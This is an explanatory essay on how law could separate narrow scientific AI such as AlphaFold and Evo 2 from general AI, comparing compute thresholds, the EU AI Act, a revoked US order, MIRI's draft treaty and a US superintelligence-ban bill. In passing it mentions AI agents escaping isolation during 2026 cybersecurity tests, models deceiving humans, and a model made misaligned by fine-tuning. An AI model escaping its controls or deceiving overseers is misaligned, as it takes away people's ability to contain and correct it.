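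*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Senator Sanders's office, describes OpenAI's escaped agents and then cites the recent use of AI to create new viruses as a sign that AI could help develop biological weapons. The announcement doesn't name the research. The best-known example is the bacteria-infecting virus mentioned earlier, which scientists designed with Evo, a family of models trained on DNA. Evo can't hold a conversation or operate a computer. Its success is a reason to watch biological design tools closely, but we can learn very little from it about systems that exceed people across many domains.

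### Is AlphaFold a first step?

Many of these arguments treat AlphaFold as an early step towards general intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists this kind of reasoning first among four fallacies about AI in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). People see a machine do something remarkable in one area and assume that the whole field has moved closer to human-like intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had earlier called this the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

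Mitchell gave three examples of systems that people had described as steps of this kind: Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997; Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*; and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

The first two are still good examples. Nobody extended Deep Blue's chess search into a system that could write letters, and general-purpose models didn't grow out of Watson. GPT-3 is no longer a good example, because its successors now prove research-level theorems and carry out long programming tasks. Mitchell thought common sense would be the obstacle between narrow systems and general ones, but language models have since partly overcome it.

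It is still a fallacy to treat success at one task as enough to show progress towards all the others, but knowing this doesn't help identify which successes are dead ends. In 2021, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 were both impressive neural networks with obvious gaps. It was already clear, though, that GPT-3 could attempt tasks its developers had never trained it for, such as translating a sentence after seeing a few examples, while AlphaFold could only predict protein structures. Whether a system can attempt such tasks is better evidence of a step towards generality than how well it does at its best task.

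Methods can also move between fields even when the trained systems don't. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on attention, a technique researchers had developed for translating languages. AlphaZero's way of learning from exact results influenced later work on training language models to reason. Narrow research contributed to general systems in this way, but improving a chess engine's play did not produce a general system.

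Mitchell's point applies to safety as much as to skill. If AlphaFold isn't a small general intelligence, its good behaviour isn't evidence of how a general intelligence would behave. A speaker can't consistently call AlphaFold an early form of general AI when describing its benefits and a completely different technology when asked about the risks.

### What opinion polls measure

Commentators sometimes claim that scientific successes have made the public more relaxed about AI in general. To test this, pollsters would have to ask about narrow and general systems separately, and preferably measure how the successes of narrow systems affect opinions about general ones.

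Polls show that people distinguish between uses of AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about three-quarters of US adults said AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and about two-thirds said the same about developing new medicines. A large majority wanted it to play no role in advising people about their religious faith. Half of the respondents were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only one in ten were more excited than concerned.

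Another 2025 survey, by the Future of Life Institute, asked 2,000 US adults about AI that exceeds human abilities. Nearly two-thirds thought that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. The institute, which Aguirre co-founded, campaigns for limits on such systems, and people may answer differently when a question mentions danger. Still, the two surveys together suggest that many Americans would welcome AI in weather forecasting and drug research but want to hold back more general systems.

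Neither survey measured how AlphaFold affected anyone's views. Some people who welcomed AI in medicine may have been thinking of ChatGPT, since Pew's question didn't specify a kind of system. Even a strong correlation between liking medical AI and trusting general AI might only mean that some people like technology in general.

A fairly cheap experiment could show whether protein prediction has changed opinion about general AI. Researchers could give half of the participants a short article about AlphaFold and the rest an article on something else, then ask everyone whether companies should be free to build more capable general agents. If opinion was evenly split beforehand, about 1,600 people in each group would give a good chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference. Until someone reports such a result, the claim that protein prediction has changed opinion is unsupported.

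### Drawing the line with a number

A law that treats narrow and general systems differently has to define the difference. Many proposals start with the amount of computation used in training, because officials can estimate it before anyone knows what a model can do. This computation is counted in *floating-point operations* (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications.

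Evo 2, a model published by the Arc Institute in 2025, is a good test of such rules because it is very large and has a limited subject. It learned to predict the next letter in DNA sequences from organisms across the tree of life. Biologists use it to estimate whether a mutation is harmful and to write new sequences. For networks of this kind, a standard approximation is

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training fragments

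The factor of six arises because the program does about two operations per weight to make each prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the weights. The largest version of Evo 2 has about 40.3 billion weights and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the total is

6 × (40.3 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to its developers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI language model with public weights. The language model therefore took only about five times as much computation as ESM3.

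The European Union's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models, who must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act defines these models by their "significant generality" and their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which left many developers unsure whether they were covered. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) to help them work out whether they were.

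The European Commission says a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Evo 2 easily meets the first condition but probably fails the second, because the strings of letters it writes are DNA, which isn't language in the ordinary sense. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, the Commission's guidelines give weather models as an example of models likely to fall outside the rules.

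Both conditions are only indicative. A company might use 10²⁴ operations to train a program that only turns speech into text. The program would meet both conditions, but the company could argue that it lacks significant generality. A smaller model could still be covered if it handled a wide range of tasks well. The Commission had first proposed a threshold of 10²². It says the guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

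Under the guidelines, a company that further trains an existing general-purpose model becomes responsible for the result as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. This sensibly spares small firms that adapt a language model for their own customers from a provider's responsibilities. But as Technology's Legal Edge points out, the amount of extra training is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. For example, the training on insecure code that misaligned GPT-4o used a tiny fraction of the original computation.

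The United States had a rule that did almost the opposite. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report to the government on its training, how they protected its weights, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

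The low biological threshold made sense if the main concern was misuse, since people can misuse narrow tools too. ESM3, announced while the order was in force, was about ten times over the limit. But size is an uncertain guide to danger here too. A small model trained on dangerous viruses could be more worrying than Evo 2, whose developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data.

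The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI goes much further than reporting. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations worldwide, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and it would last until researchers had learned to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

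Evo 2 used about twice the training compute that the treaty allows, and ESM3 exceeded the cap by 7%. Scher and colleagues want to protect "safe, application-specific" uses of AI, such as self-driving cars. They introduce this exemption when they describe the treaty's limits on research, but mention no exception when they state the cap on training. A team that wanted to train a successor to Evo 2 would therefore presumably have to persuade the treaty's technical body that a genome model was safe, which could be hard because such a model can write new genetic sequences.

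Even a weather model might need approval. GraphCast's developers trained it for about four weeks on 32 chips, each capable of at most 275 trillion operations a second, so the training used no more than 2.1 × 10²² operations. Chips rarely run at full speed, but even at half speed the total would be about 1.1 × 10²², just above the threshold for monitoring.

| Rule | Evo 2 (genomes) | gpt-oss-120B (language) |
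|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Probably exempt | Covered |
| Extra EU duties, presumed above 10²⁵ | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| 2023 US order, now revoked | Report required | No report required |
| MIRI's draft treaty | New training run banned unless exempted | New training run banned |

The table treats each model as if someone were training or releasing it under the rule in question. The European and American rules give opposite results, although both count the same operations. Neither would be a good substitute for the other, because the European duties are mostly about informing the businesses and people who will use a model for many different purposes, while the American order singled out a subject in which even a narrow model might be dangerous.

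### Why a fixed number doesn't stay in the right place

The treaty relies on computation because inspectors can find and watch the chips that perform it. Scher and colleagues would require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. If each chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16 of them would need about 11 years to train Evo 2. A secret project would need far more chips to finish sooner, which would make it easier to detect.

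The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only

10²⁴ / 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²¹

To keep general systems at the same level, officials would have to lower the cap to this number. But that is roughly the computation used to train AlphaFold 2, whose main training run used 128 processor cores for about eleven days, or at most 7.5 × 10²¹ operations. A cap that AlphaFold's successors could easily stay under today might therefore forbid them in a few years, even though protein prediction had become no more dangerous.

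This is one reason Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on more efficient training methods. They hope to keep the restrictions narrow so that people can still develop beneficial specialised systems, but the two kinds of research overlap. The attention mechanism made language models possible and also improved protein prediction. A treaty inspector reading a paper on it in 2017 would have struggled to decide whether the restrictions should cover it. Scher and colleagues accept that the restrictions would have to be somewhat broad within AI. They think this is justified because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

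### Drawing the line by ability

Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways, both based on what a system can do. The first definition covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

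AlphaFold meets neither definition, no matter how accurate it becomes. A definition based on breadth therefore separates narrow systems from general ones better than a count of operations does, and it wouldn't need to change each time training became more efficient.

But the bill also bans systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill describes these as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call reports that others include deceiving humans and helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

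A narrow system could have some of these traits. A biological design tool might help with a weapon but be useless for everything else. A program that only arranges components on computer chips might greatly speed up AI research by making the chips faster. A court would have to decide whether such traits "could lead to" superintelligence in a system with no other abilities, and how much a system must help before its help counts. A tool that tells a chemist only what is already in a textbook adds almost nothing to the danger.

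According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had written rules. The summary doesn't define "advanced" or mention an exemption for scientific or medical tools. Casar's assurance that the bill wouldn't pause all AI shows what the sponsors intend, but a company that makes a drug-design model would want that assurance written into the law.

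But Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw general-purpose models already in use, because its sponsors say that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. The sponsors may intend this, since they argue that companies have already lost control of such models. Even so, the word "superintelligence" in the bill's title understates how much it would ban. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI, which he thought might attract some Republicans.

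A draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office excludes from its definition of an AI chatbot services that give only limited replies in context and are "unable to respond on a range of topics outside of a narrow specified purpose". The exclusion depends on what the finished service can do, regardless of how much computation went into it.

This is close to what most people mean by a narrow system, but the word "unable" makes it hard to apply. Suppose an airline builds a booking assistant from a general-purpose model and instructs it to discuss only flights. It will usually refuse other topics, but a persistent customer may get it to write a poem or explain a medical condition. The assistant has general abilities and is narrow only because it was instructed to be. A chess engine, by contrast, is unable to discuss medicine no matter how someone asks.

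### Rules made for narrow systems

Before ChatGPT, regulators mostly dealt with AI that made one kind of prediction about people, such as whether an applicant would repay a loan. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that lawmakers are now applying the tools they developed for such systems to general-purpose AI, where several work badly.

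An examiner auditing a lending program can take past loans that the developers kept out of training, compare the program's predictions with what happened, and check whether its errors fall more heavily on one group. The examiner knows what the program is for and which inputs it will receive, and someone else can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task to examine. Testers use sets of questions meant to measure abilities such as reasoning, but the results may not predict how the model will behave when a hospital adds its own instructions and data.

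Wang and colleagues doubt that developers can assess every serious harm before release. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to judge whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm before they made it public. The answer would have depended largely on how other people later modified and used the model.

Some legislation applies requirements suited to narrow systems to general ones as well. A New Mexico bill defined AI broadly enough to include systems that generate content, but would have required companies to disclose the "factors in the data" behind an output. A bank can list these factors for a lending program that uses income, debts and payment history, but a company can't give a comparable list for a paragraph from a language model that learned from trillions of fragments of text.

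Responsibility is also harder to assign. The developer of a lending program usually works with the lender and can foresee what might go wrong. A general-purpose model may pass from its developer to a firm that trains it further, then to another that builds it into a product, and finally to a customer. Courts are reluctant to hold people liable for harms they couldn't foresee, and don't blame telephone makers for crimes planned by phone. Product law has rules for faulty components, but they depend on a court being able to tell the component from the finished product. Further training mixes the original model and the changes to it in the same weights.

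General-purpose models also raise legal problems that lending programs rarely did, including copyright in what they write, false statements about real people, and help with weapons. Each problem has its own body of law and its own experts. A single rule for "AI" covering all of them would have to omit most of the details that matter.

Wang and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should generally regulate uses and their consequences, regardless of the technology behind them. They think computation thresholds tend to catch the wrong systems and might, for example, cover harmless climate modelling. Thresholds also encourage evasion. A developer in ESM3's position could get under a cap of 10²⁴ operations by training for slightly less time, with almost no effect on the model. Seed producers did something similar when the European Union placed strict rules on crops altered by one genetic technique.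 They turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may carry comparable or greater risks.

Their two categories don't fit every scientific system. They describe a task-specific model as one that learns from examples with known answers, and a general-purpose model as one that learns by predicting missing parts of its data, without being trained for a particular task. AlphaFold belongs mostly in the first group. Evo 2 learned in the second way and can do several jobs without separate training for each, but they all involve DNA. Regulators would therefore group Evo 2 with ChatGPT if they classified it by training method, but with AlphaFold if they classified it by use.

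Wang and colleagues do allow technical thresholds as a last resort, but only when three conditions hold: rules about uses are impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself; and the threshold's benefits outweigh its harms. People who fear a loss of control would say that advanced agents meet all three. Rules about lending, hiring or medical advice wouldn't have prevented the break-ins of 2026, because nobody was using the agents for those things.

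As an alternative to a computation threshold, lawmakers could regulate the testing itself, for example by requiring developers to isolate agents from the internet during cybersecurity tests and to report any escape. Such a rule would have applied directly to the 2026 incidents, and it wouldn't affect a team training a protein predictor, however much computation the training used.
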